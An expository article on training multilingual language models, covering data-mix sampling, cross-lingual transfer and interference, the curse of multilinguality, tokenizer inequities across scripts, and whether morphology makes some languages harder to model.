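Current models train on trillions of tokens, so even a billion tokens in one language is less than 0.1% of the total. Many languages reach 100,000 tokens only because someone has translated the Bible into them, and a model that learns a language from scripture is unlikely to learn how people chat or write contracts in it.

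### How sampling changes the mix

Developers do not have to use each language in proportion to its text. They can favour English even more than the web does: Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were not English. Or they can favour small languages, usually by temperature sampling, which draws text from language *i* with probability

p_i = q_i^α / Σ_j q_j^α

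Here q_i is language i's share of the available text, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α = 1, every language keeps its share of the available text, and when α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Some developers report a temperature τ instead, where α = 1/τ.

Suppose one language has 99 billion tokens, another has 1 billion, and the developer trains on 100 billion in total. Setting α = 0.3 reduces the ratio between the two languages in training from 99:1 to about 4:1 (99^0.3 ≈ 4).

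| α | Small language's share | Passes over its text | Tokens from the large language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 99.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9 | 90.9 billion |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 | 79.9 billion |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50 | 50.0 billion |

The small language now makes up a fifth of the training, but the model trains on the same billion tokens twenty times. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that returns diminish after about four passes and that heavy repetition eventually makes models worse, large ones sooner than small ones. The large language also loses about a fifth of its text.

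Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, found that a sampling exponent of α = 0.3 was the best compromise for a model of 100 languages. Higher values helped English and French, and lower values helped Swahili and Urdu.

Later evidence is less favourable to temperature sampling. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With natural proportions, the loss in English (the average penalty for wrong predictions) was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. With temperature sampling at an α of about 0.3, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the average loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and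 colleagues blame the extra weight that temperature sampling gives to noisy text from the smallest languages. However, an average can hide gains in those languages.

They also report that English benchmark scores were 5.5 to 7.5 points higher with natural proportions, and attribute this to the larger amounts of German and French. That explanation is doubtful, because with 25 languages, temperature sampling gave a slightly lower English loss than natural proportions but a benchmark score almost 7 points lower. Something other than better prediction of English must be involved.

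### Why languages help or hinder each other

Catalan has far less text than Spanish, but the two share many words and much of their grammar. A model that has learned to predict Spanish therefore has much of what it needs to predict Catalan. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It helps most when a language has little text of its own, because the model then has the most left to learn. Facts can also transfer between languages, so a fact that appears only in English text may help a model answer a question in Arabic.

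Interference, the opposite effect, has two main causes. One is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every added language brings words, constructions and facts that compete for them.

The other is conflict between gradients. A gradient is the list of changes that would increase the model's penalty fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If languages A and B have gradients g_A and g_B, a joint training step of size η changes A's penalty by approximately

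ΔL_A ≈ −η (‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_B)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the last term is positive and B speeds up the learning of A. When they conflict, the term is negative and B slows the learning of A. If the negative term is larger in magnitude than ‖g_A‖², the step makes the model worse at A. Shani and colleagues report that such conflicts are common when a model trains on distant languages together.

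### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues coined the phrase "curse of multilinguality" for the point at which interference outweighs transfer. They trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

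Larger networks brought the 30-language model level with the 7-language one, which supports the capacity explanation, but the 100-language model still lagged behind. All the models had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so each language had fewer tokens of its own as the number of languages grew. This probably caused part of the loss in performance.

Chang and colleagues then ran a much larger controlled study, with more than 10,000 small models and 252 languages. For a language with 1 million tokens, adding text from ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself, compared with 22% for ten dissimilar languages. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of the language's own text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Similar languages did slightly more harm here than dissimilar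 ones.

Chang and colleagues concluded that training one model on many languages may not be the best choice for any of them. But their largest models had about 45 million parameters, 15,000 times fewer than Mistral-Large-3, so they ran out of capacity early.

The curse of multilinguality is milder in larger models. Foroutan and colleagues found almost no harm from adding languages in natural proportions when the languages already included kept the same amount of text. Adding English to a fixed 90 billion tokens of other languages also did little harm, even when English made up 60% of the mix. When they instead fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so that English displaced other text, the loss on the other languages rose once English passed roughly 40% to 50%. Much of the apparent interference between languages may therefore be due to a shortage of text.

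Longpre and colleagues estimated what it would cost to avoid the curse. From a set of 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^a + B · K^ψ / D^b

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The exponents on K, φ and ψ, describe the effect of adding languages. Their fitted values are φ = 0.11, so more languages require a larger model, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because of transfer.

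To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much compute. On this estimate, overcoming the curse of multilinguality requires compute that grows roughly in line with the number of languages. But the estimate assumes equal amounts of text from every language and does not account for repeated text, and most of the world's languages do not have that much text.

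Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds, in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, that capacity need not be a serious obstacle. They require that embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents meanings, have the same pattern of similarities between concepts in every language, and that translations of a word lie closer together than words with different meanings. They construct such a space by taking the list of numbers for each concept and attaching a short label, also made of numbers, that identifies the language. The number of sufficiently distinct labels grows exponentially with their length, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages, while the larger model that Conneau and colleagues trained used 1,024 numbers per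 token.

The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not find it. The proof also leaves out the capacity a model needs to store each language's words and grammar. In Bafna and colleagues' own tests on small trained models, performance declined as the number of languages grew. The size of the decline depended on the computing budget and the sampling method.

### Family or script

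If languages mainly helped their relatives, developers could plan the training data family by family. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, built a scaling law on this assumption. For a given model size and amount of data, it predicts the loss of each group of languages from that group's share of the training data alone:

L_i = L*_i · p_i^(−γ_i)

L*_i is the loss when the group supplies all the data, and γ_i measures how sensitive the group's loss is to its share of the data. Halving the Indian languages' share (γ = 0.131) raises their loss by 9.5%, while halving the Germanic languages' share (γ = 0.068) raises theirs by 4.8%.

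To test the assumption, He and colleagues kept the Romance share fixed and replaced Germanic text with Slavic. The Romance loss barely changed. This would happen if neither Germanic nor Slavic text helped Romance, or if both helped it equally, so the test cannot rule out transfer between groups. The groups are also defined inconsistently. Germanic, Romance and Slavic are branches of one family, Indo-European, while the "Indic" group combines four Indo-European languages, such as Hindi, with four Dravidian ones, such as Tamil.

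In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found clear transfer between language families. They trained two models on half Chinese text, with almost all the rest in Spanish for one and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese had a much lower loss in Chinese, although Chinese is related to neither language. They attribute this to the many words that Japanese and Chinese share in writing.

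Adding English text can also help a model learn a language about as much as adding text from a close relative. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages plus a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally when the added language made up no more than half of the data. Above 60%, when very little text in the other languages was left, Russian helped slightly more. Adding both gave the lowest loss, which suggests that relatedness and the breadth of English text each help.

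The most extensive measurements are those of Longpre and colleagues, who estimated transfer between 38 languages in both directions. They first counted the tokens *d* that a model needs to reach a certain loss when it trains on the target language alone. They then counted the tokens *t* that a model needs to reach the same loss when half its text is in a second language. The score is

transfer = (2d − t) / d

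If *d* is 42 billion tokens, a bilingual model that needs 84 billion has trained on as much of the target language as the first model. The second language has neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. If the bilingual model needs 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

Sharing a script and sharing a family both improved the score, but script had the larger effect. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so adding a second language hurt more often than it helped, even with a common script. English was still among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Hebrew, which has its own script and is unrelated to most of the others, was among the most helpful for 11. Longpre and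 colleagues measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals, so individual scores are less reliable than the averages.

*Interference Matrix* supports the result on script but not the one on family. For this study, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on every pair of 83 languages, with a million sentences for each language. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, but languages of the same family did not. Bosnian, when paired with Croatian, was the only language that gained from a partner. Alastruey and colleagues deliberately used models small enough to exaggerate interference. Script is not a reliable guide to individual pairs, since they list Xhosa among the partners that interfere strongly with Dutch, though both languages use the Latin alphabet.

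Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that syntactic similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in how much a language gained, and that adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. They did not test script separately, and they acknowledge that syntactic similarity may partly be a proxy for ancestry.

Script predicted transfer between languages better than family did in the two studies that compared them directly, probably because languages with a common script can share tokens. Longpre and colleagues found that family had some additional effect in their larger models. Neither script nor family predicts transfer well enough to replace measuring it.

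### Transfer is often one-sided

If training on one language improves a model's performance in another, the reverse is not necessarily true. Across all the pairs that Longpre and colleagues studied, the correlation between transfer in the two directions was −0.11, close to zero. Pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, tend to benefit each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian do not, and neither do Russian and Vietnamese. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative transfer scores with every other language.

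Alastruey and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Welsh did little harm to performance in other languages, but they did a lot of harm to performance in Welsh. On average, low-resource languages were both more easily harmed and more harmful to others, even though every language had the same number of sentences. The researchers suspect that the text in these languages is of poorer quality, in which case some of the apparent incompatibility between languages comes from the data.

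English training data helps a model learn other languages more than data in those languages helps it learn English. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual training reduced efficiency most for English, so a developer who cares mainly about English has a reason to leave other languages out.

### What the remedies gain and cost

Rebalancing the training data takes fewer resources than the other remedies. He et al. used their scaling law to calculate the best share of data for each language group in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, then trained the model on that mix. The losses below are relative to that of a model trained only on the given language group, which would score 1.

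| Group | Share by amount of text | Optimised share | Loss by amount of text | Loss with optimised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 28.1% | 12.6% | 1.095 | 1.160 |
| Romance | 26.5% | 17.0% | 1.100 | 1.151 |
| Slavic | 24.5% | 18.8% | 1.133 | 1.176 |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 21.9% | 1.248 | 1.198 |
| "Indic" | 7.9% | 29.7% | 1.405 | 1.218 |

The Indian languages' loss fell by 13%, while the Germanic loss rose by 6%. The total improved by only 1.3%, so the main effect is to redistribute performance. Giving all five groups equal shares achieved almost half of that improvement without any calculation. The optimum also depends on what the developer optimises, and the formula can't be used to decide which objective is fairer. When He and colleagues summed raw losses instead of relative ones, the best share for the Indian languages in a smaller model fell from 29.8% to 12.4%.

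Changing the order in which a model trains on languages does not help. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting training with English, or with a few large languages, and adding the rest later. The losses in the other languages were about the same as when the model trained on all the languages from the start.

Adding English has larger measured benefits when text in the target language is scarce. Jeha and colleagues took 200 million tokens of Arabic and compared repeating them with mixing in English. Mixing in English reduced loss in Arabic by as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would. For accuracy on simple science questions, it was equivalent to having 2 to 13 times as much Arabic, and the benefit grew with the size of the model. At 1.43 billion parameters, the model trained on Arabic alone had an accuracy of roughly 31% in Arabic, and adding English raised this by 6.3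 points.

The best training mix for the bilingual model was only 10% Arabic. That model needed more computing time, with a budget of 97 billion tokens compared with 20 billion for the Arabic model. The experiment may make the method look better than it is, because Arabic text is in reality plentiful and probably cleaner than that of a truly small language, and because the test questions were machine-translated from English.

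Models for one language family or region avoid some interference and use no capacity on distant languages. Earlier examples include AfriBERTa, for 11 African languages, and IndicNLP, for 12 Indian ones. The difference Chang and colleagues measured, 33% against 22%, roughly indicates how much choosing similar languages helps when text is scarce.

Training such a model from scratch, however, requires a lot of text. Longpre and colleagues compared training a single-language model from scratch with adapting an existing multilingual one. Adaptation gave better results at first, and training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. FineWeb2, a large public web collection, has about 55 billion tokens of Arabic, so even an Arabic model would need roughly three to five passes over that text to reach that range. For most smaller languages, adapting a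 multilingual model is the only realistic choice.

A developer can also give each group of languages some parameters of its own and share the rest across all languages. Shani and colleagues recommend this because it reduces conflict while preserving useful transfer, though they do not say how large the gains are. The added parameters make the model larger, and the developer has to decide which languages to group together. Given the transfer measurements, grouping them by family alone would be a poor choice.

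The remaining option is to obtain more text. Anthropic (2026) reports that it curated better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and that its models improved as a result, but it gives no figures. Where little original text exists, developers can have a model write new text or translate English text, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori. Translation can supply subjects that a small web collection lacks, but it works worst in the languages with the least original text, and its errors then become training data. The Arabic experiment suggests that a model can gain some of the same knowledge directly from the English originals. It still has to train on original text in a language to learn how speakers write.

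## Writing systems and tokenizers

Developers count training text in tokens, but with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, a billion tokens of Telugu contain about half as much content as a billion tokens of English. The difference arises in two steps. A language's script determines how many bytes a text takes up, and the tokenizer then groups those bytes into tokens. Both steps can put a language at a disadvantage before training begins, whatever its family.

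### Bytes per character

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Almost all text today uses UTF-8, an encoding that gives each character between one and four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Chinese or Devanagari character three. Latin letters with added accents or dots also take more bytes than plain ones, such as two for French é and three for Yoruba ọ. The word "Hindi" takes five bytes in English and 18 in Hindi (हिन्दी), because UTF-8 encodes each consonant, each vowel sign and the mark that joins two consonants as a separate three-byte character.

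The byte premium measures this difference for whole texts:

byte premium of L = bytes of a text in L / bytes of the same text in English

A script that uses many bytes per character does not always have a high byte premium. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024), which calculates byte premiums for 1,155 languages, gives the example of Mandarin, which uses three bytes per character but needs fewer characters to express the same content.

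### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and merges the most common pair into a new token throughout the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order.

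Suppose the sample has 24 English words and three Finnish ones. In English, "than" appears ten times, "that" eight times and "hat" six times. In Finnish, "talo" (house) appears twice and "talot" (houses) once. To keep the example short, each letter starts as one token.

| Merge | Most common pair | Occurrences | "that" | "talo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | t · h · a · t | t · a · l · o |
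| 1 | h + a | 24 | t · ha · t | t · a · l · o |
| 2 | t + ha | 18 | tha · t | t · a · l · o |
| 3 | tha + n | 10 | tha · t | t · a · l · o |
| 4 | tha + t | 8 | that | t · a · l · o |
| 5 | ha + t | 6 | that | t · a · l · o |

After five merges, every English word is a single token, while the Finnish words are still separate letters. Their most common pairs occur only three times each, so the first Finnish merge would come sixth. Fertility expresses the result as a number:

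fertility = number of tokens / number of words

The ratio is 24/24 = 1 for English and 13/3 ≈ 4.3 for Finnish. Finnish has the higher ratio here only because it is rarer in the sample, not because it is harder to compress.

In a real tokenizer, a Devanagari letter starts as three bytes and needs two merges to become one token. Letters of a script that is rare in the tokenizer's training sample may never become single tokens. Odia, an Indo-European language of eastern India with its own script, is an extreme case. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), the tokenizer of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B uses 13.6 tokens per Odia word, and Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, uses 18.2.

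The rules for splitting text before the first merge can also put a language at a disadvantage. Tokenizers usually split text at spaces and punctuation, and merges cannot cross these splits. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) explains that the rule in OpenAI's GPT-2 did not count Indic vowel signs as letters and split words at them. The Hindi word भाषा ("language") consists of two consonants, each followed by a vowel sign, so this rule cuts it into four pieces that no later merge can join.

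### One greeting in three languages

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* gives token counts in 20 languages for one greeting, which begins in English "Hello, my name is GPT-4o." The counts are for o200k_base, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists it as GPT-5's tokenizer, and Hakimov and colleagues used it to count tokens for GPT-5.4.

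| | English | Gujarati | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Indo-European | Indo-European | Dravidian |
| Words | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Bytes | 82 | 229 | 248 |
| Byte premium | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Tokens | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| Tokens relative to English | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
| Fertility | 1.41 | 2.06 | 3.21 |
| Share of a 128,000-token context window | 0.019% | 0.026% | 0.035% |
| Copies that fit in the window | 5,333 | 3,878 | 2,844 |

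A context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. One greeting uses a tiny share of it, but the ratios stay the same for long documents and larger windows.

The tokenizer compensates for much of the difference in bytes. Gujarati needs 2.79 times as many bytes as English but only 1.38 times as many tokens. OpenAI's previous tokenizer needed 145 tokens for the Gujarati greeting and 159 for the Telugu one. The script, grammar and wording were the same for both tokenizers, so most of the earlier disadvantage came from the older tokenizer's vocabulary. Language family does not explain the remaining differences, since Tamil, a Dravidian language like Telugu, needs 35 tokens, only two more than Gujarati.

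Fertility, the number of tokens per word, exaggerates Telugu's disadvantage because Telugu uses fewer, longer words than English. Telugu has 2.28 times as many tokens per word as English but only 1.88 times as many for the whole greeting. Somide's "premium" divides a language's tokens per word by English's, which gives 7.36 for Amharic on o200k_base. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, instead compared token counts for the same sentences in both languages and got 5.91.

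Some measures of tokenizer efficiency can also be misleading when comparing scripts. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per character for Chinese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 therefore has a fertility of 0.37 in Thai, which cannot be compared with an English figure in tokens per word. Bytes per token can mislead too. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), o200k_base averages 7.84 bytes per token in Nepali and 4.95 in English, so Nepali looks better compressed, but it uses 2.32 tokens per word, against 1.23 in English. Comparing token counts for the same sentences in each language avoids both problems.

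Churchill and Skiena took 997 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages and measured how many tokens each language needs for every English token.

| Language | Family | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | Sino-Tibetan | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hebrew | Afro-Asiatic | 3.68 | 3.69 | 1.49 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
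| Bengali | Indo-European | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | Kra-Dai | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding tokens to GPT-4's. The added tokens nearly halved the number needed for Hindi text but barely changed the number for Bengali, a closely related language with a different script. New tokens usually help only languages written in the same script. Shan, a language of Myanmar, still needs eight times as many tokens as English on the newest of the three tokenizers.

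### How extra tokens can hurt performance

A model learns less from a fixed number of training tokens when a language needs more tokens to express the same content. For example, 100 million tokens of Shan contain about as much content as 12 million tokens of English. Reported token counts for such languages therefore overstate how much content the model has trained on.

Extra tokens also reduce how much text fits into the context window. By Somide's calculation, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba and 14,000 of Amharic. An Amharic word usually carries more content than an English one, so the share of English content that fits in Amharic is closer to 17% (1/5.91) than to Somide's 13.6%. An application that gives a model reference documents in Amharic would still have to leave out most of what fits in English. The extra tokens also make answers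 slower and more expensive.

Another problem is where tokenizers split words. Splitting "unrelated" into "un", "relat" and "ed" gives the model parts that also occur in other words, such as "relat" in "relatable". Words in a rare language are often split into meaningless fragments, and some tokens contain only part of a character. Shani and colleagues point out that unrelated characters can then share a token simply because their codes share a byte. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which giving a word fragment its own token, rather than representing it as two, raised the probability a model assigned to it by up to 17 times.

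In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured how much of a tokenizer's vocabulary each language uses. For 3,000 Arabic sentences, a Qwen3 model's tokenizer used only 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew also had low shares in nearly all the models, and translation involving them was poor. Across 22 translation directions, the correlation between this share and translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, depending on the model. However, Qian and Scherrer use the share as a proxy for the amount of training text, so the correlation cannot show how much of the problem the tokenizer itself causes.

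### Better compression does not reliably raise accuracy

Somide compared token premiums with GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests in 15 African languages and found practically no correlation (0.04). Swahili and Wolof have almost the same premium, about 1.5, but GPT-4o scored 74.4% in Swahili and 37.0% in Wolof. It scored 59.3% in Amharic, which has by far the highest premium. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy to the amount of training text. The result suggests that extra tokens are not a major cause of errors, but with only 15 languages, differences in training text could hide a real effect of the tokenizer.

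Meister's experiments largely remove that difficulty. She trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, using 46 tokenizer set-ups, 29 of them in the main comparison. She measured prediction error in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a tokenizer cuts the text. In the 31 languages the models had trained on, better compression correlated with lower error (−0.51). How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary predicted error better (−0.80). But compression had no significant correlation with accuracy on grammar tests, either in English or across languages. The models were too small to do better than chance at reading comprehension, so the experiments don't show whether tokenizers affect it.

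A higher token count does not always go with weaker performance. Hakimov and colleagues report that Claude's tokenizer produces on average 50% more tokens than the median model's in the official EU languages, from 11% more in Bulgarian to 92% more in German. Yet in the dialogue games, Claude Opus 4.8 performed better in the Germanic languages than in any other group.

The choice of tokenizer still matters. Meister cites an earlier study in which replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks and languages. The effect was about as large as that of differences in the language's share of the training data. A tokenizer made for one language changes where words are split, not just how many tokens they produce, and gives the model more suitable units. Token count reflects only part of that advantage, which is why it predicts accuracy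 poorly.

### Script groups in a test of spatial reasoning

If script matters for performance, languages that share a script should have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It tests models on household scenes described in eight languages, asking where objects are, how the scene would look from another position, and what changes after someone moves something. Native speakers checked the translations and rewrote unnatural ones.

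For nine models, they calculated how far each language's score lay above or below that model's own average on the three most demanding levels. A clustering program then grouped languages with similar patterns, without any information about script or family. It produced three groups:

- English, German and Spanish
- Chinese, Japanese and Korean
- Arabic and Thai

Chinese, Japanese and Korean belong to three different families, so ancestry cannot explain the second group. Script does not fully explain it either, because Japanese combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own and Korean uses Hangul, an alphabet. The three languages also share many words of Chinese origin and have plenty of digital text. Arabic and Thai share neither a script nor a family, but both scored low. Arabic was on average 25 points below English and Thai 20, compared with 10 to 11 points for the other two groups.

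English, German and Spanish use the same alphabet but are also all Indo-European, so they would be grouped together by either script or family. With eight languages, the result could be due to script, training data or both, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data in each script is responsible. A stronger test would add Turkish and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet but are unrelated to English, and Hindi and Urdu, which are largely the same spoken language in two scripts.

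### Changing the vocabulary

The most direct remedy is to give neglected scripts more tokens. Somide found that Meta reduced the average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, from 9.26 in Llama 3.1 to 3.24 in Llama 4. Llama 4 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000, and was trained on far more multilingual text. A larger vocabulary alone is not enough, since o200k_base is about the same size as Llama 4's tokenizer but has a premium of 7.36 in Amharic.

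Arimbur and colleagues tested how much a better allocation of the vocabulary improves compression at the same size as o200k_base. Their tokenizer keeps vowel signs with their letters and allows tokens to span several words, such as "of the". It needs 6% fewer tokens than o200k_base in English, 72% fewer in Odia, and fewer in 161 of 204 languages, but 21% more in German and 15% more in Russian. When they gave more weight to the languages that were behind, the tokenizer moved ahead of o200k_base in 33 more languages, but it fell behind in eight others, including Finnish and Korean, and lost part of its gains in the Indian languages. More than doubling the vocabulary to 524,288 tokens put it ahead in every language except German. However, a larger vocabulary adds parameters to the model, since each token needs its own list of numbers. Arimbur and colleagues measured only compression and had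 not yet trained a model with these tokenizers.

Churchill and Skiena tried adding tokens to an existing model without retraining it. They gave a single token to each character that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, and estimated the numbers that represent the new token from those pieces. In 12 languages, a small Llama model often had similar internal values for the original and the shortened text. This is encouraging, but it does not measure accuracy.

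**Parity-aware byte-pair encoding** changes how the tokenizer chooses its merges. In Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, the program checks before each merge which language currently needs the most tokens for a set of translated sentences, and then joins the most common pair in that language. In the toy example, it would turn to Finnish as soon as the first merge had put English ahead. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

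G = Σ_i Σ_j |c_i − c_j| / (2n²μ)

Here c_i is the number of tokens language i needs for the same text, n is the number of languages and μ is the average of the c_i values. G is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens. For the English and Telugu greetings alone, with 24 and 45 tokens, G would be 0.15.

Across 30 languages, the new method reduced the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 with almost no loss of overall compression. To test accuracy, Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with two compromise versions, which make half their merges in the ordinary way and have coefficients of 0.015 and 0.019. The first version scored higher than the ordinary tokenizer in 14 of 22 languages and lower in six, but most differences were within the margin of error. Many scores were also close to chance, which makes a real effect hard to detect. The method therefore makes token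 counts fairer with no clear effect on accuracy. In Meister's later experiments, the tokenizer with the most equal token counts had one of the highest prediction errors among comparable tokenizers. She suggests, but has not tested, that tokens reserved for small languages appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them well.

A morphology-aware tokenizer cuts words between meaningful parts, so that Finnish "talot" becomes "talo" plus the plural ending "t". Ordinary tokenizers often miss these boundaries. Arimbur and colleagues measured how closely tokenizers match a reference division of words, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The tokenizer o200k_base scored 0.31 in Hindi and 0.43 in Marathi, while their own scored 0.40 and 0.52, even though it has no rules about word parts. Shani and colleagues report that morphology-aware tokenizers substantially reduce differences in prediction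 error between languages. But Meister notes that agreement with these boundaries has not consistently predicted performance.

### Changing the encoding or the script

Some researchers replace UTF-8 with other encodings. MYTE is designed to reduce the penalty for particular scripts, and SCRIPT organises characters by writing system before merging starts. Meister's results give some reason to expect such encodings to help, because models whose tokenizers split more characters in the middle tended to have higher prediction errors in the languages they had trained on (a correlation of 0.54).

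Models without tokenizers read bytes directly, so they do not depend on a vocabulary that favours English, but they are still subject to the byte premium. A model that processed the greeting byte by byte would need 3.02 times as many steps in Telugu as in English, compared with 1.88 times with o200k_base. Newer designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer group bytes into patches of varying length and start a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. This shortens the sequences, but according to Foroutan and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether it treats languages equally.

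Transliteration rewrites the text in Latin letters and leaves the model unchanged. Most letters then take one byte instead of two or three, and the text can use tokens on which the model is already well trained. Shani and colleagues report that this can improve performance in languages with little or no training text. It may also help when knowledge fails to transfer between scripts. Transliteration could greatly reduce the premium for the worst-served scripts. Somide reports a premium of 1.98 for Bambara in Latin letters and 8.92 for text in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and its close relatives.

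Hindi has less to gain, since o200k_base already needs only 1.59 times as many tokens for it as for English. Arimbur and colleagues used the same tokenizer on social media posts that mix English with Hindi in Latin letters, and counted 1.61 tokens per word, compared with 1.36 in the English translations. Informal transliteration also loses information. People usually write the distinct Hindi consonants त and ट both as "t", so a program that converts a model's answer back into Devanagari has to infer the right one from context.

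## Whether grammar makes some languages harder to model

Finnish and Turkish use the Latin alphabet and have far more text online than Irish or Maltese, but open-weight models still scored lower in them than in the Germanic languages in the dialogue games. Grammar is one possible reason. Researchers disagree about whether the structure of some languages makes them harder for models to learn, or whether they only look harder because of how developers collect, encode and split text.

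Most of the dispute concerns morphology, the way a language builds words from morphemes, its smallest meaningful parts. Agglutinative languages string together morphemes that each have one function. For example, Turkish *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) consists of *araba* (car), the plural ending *-lar* and the object ending *-ı*. In fusional languages, one ending has several functions, as in Spanish *hablo* ("I speak"), where *-o* marks person, number and tense. Many languages have features of both types.

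A Turkish word can take so many forms that a model has few examples of most of them. But the endings are regular, which should make them easier to learn, and children master regular systems early.

### What would count as intrinsic difficulty

A language is intrinsically harder to model if, under equal conditions, models predict it less well or need more text to predict it equally well. Equal conditions require training text with the same content in each language and a tokenizer that suits each language equally well.

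Even then, a worse prediction would not always reflect a flaw in the model. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, 2018) distinguish between endings that add information and endings that a good model could predict. Turkish past-tense verbs, for example, usually indicate whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it. English speakers can leave this out, so a Turkish sentence may contain more to predict. By contrast, a verb ending that repeats the number of the subject adds no information. If a model fails to predict it, a better tokenizer or network might solve the problem.

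### Why perplexity is not comparable across languages

Researchers measure prediction by surprisal, which is the training penalty expressed in bits, or by perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal per token:

surprisal(s) = −log₂ p(s)

perplexity(s) = 2^(surprisal(s) / number of tokens)

Suppose a sentence and its translation both have a surprisal of 40 bits. If the tokenizer splits the original into 10 tokens and the translation into 20, the original averages 4 bits per token, a perplexity of 16, and the translation averages 2 bits per token, a perplexity of 4. The translation seems much easier to predict, although the models gave both sentences the same probability.

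Counting bits per character has a similar flaw. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of Czech *puč* and German *Putsch*, which mean the same and sound alike. If each word has a surprisal of 12 bits, Czech has 4 bits per letter and German has 2, only because German spells the final sound with four letters. They therefore compare the total surprisal of translated texts, dividing by the length of the English version so that the divisor is the same for every language.

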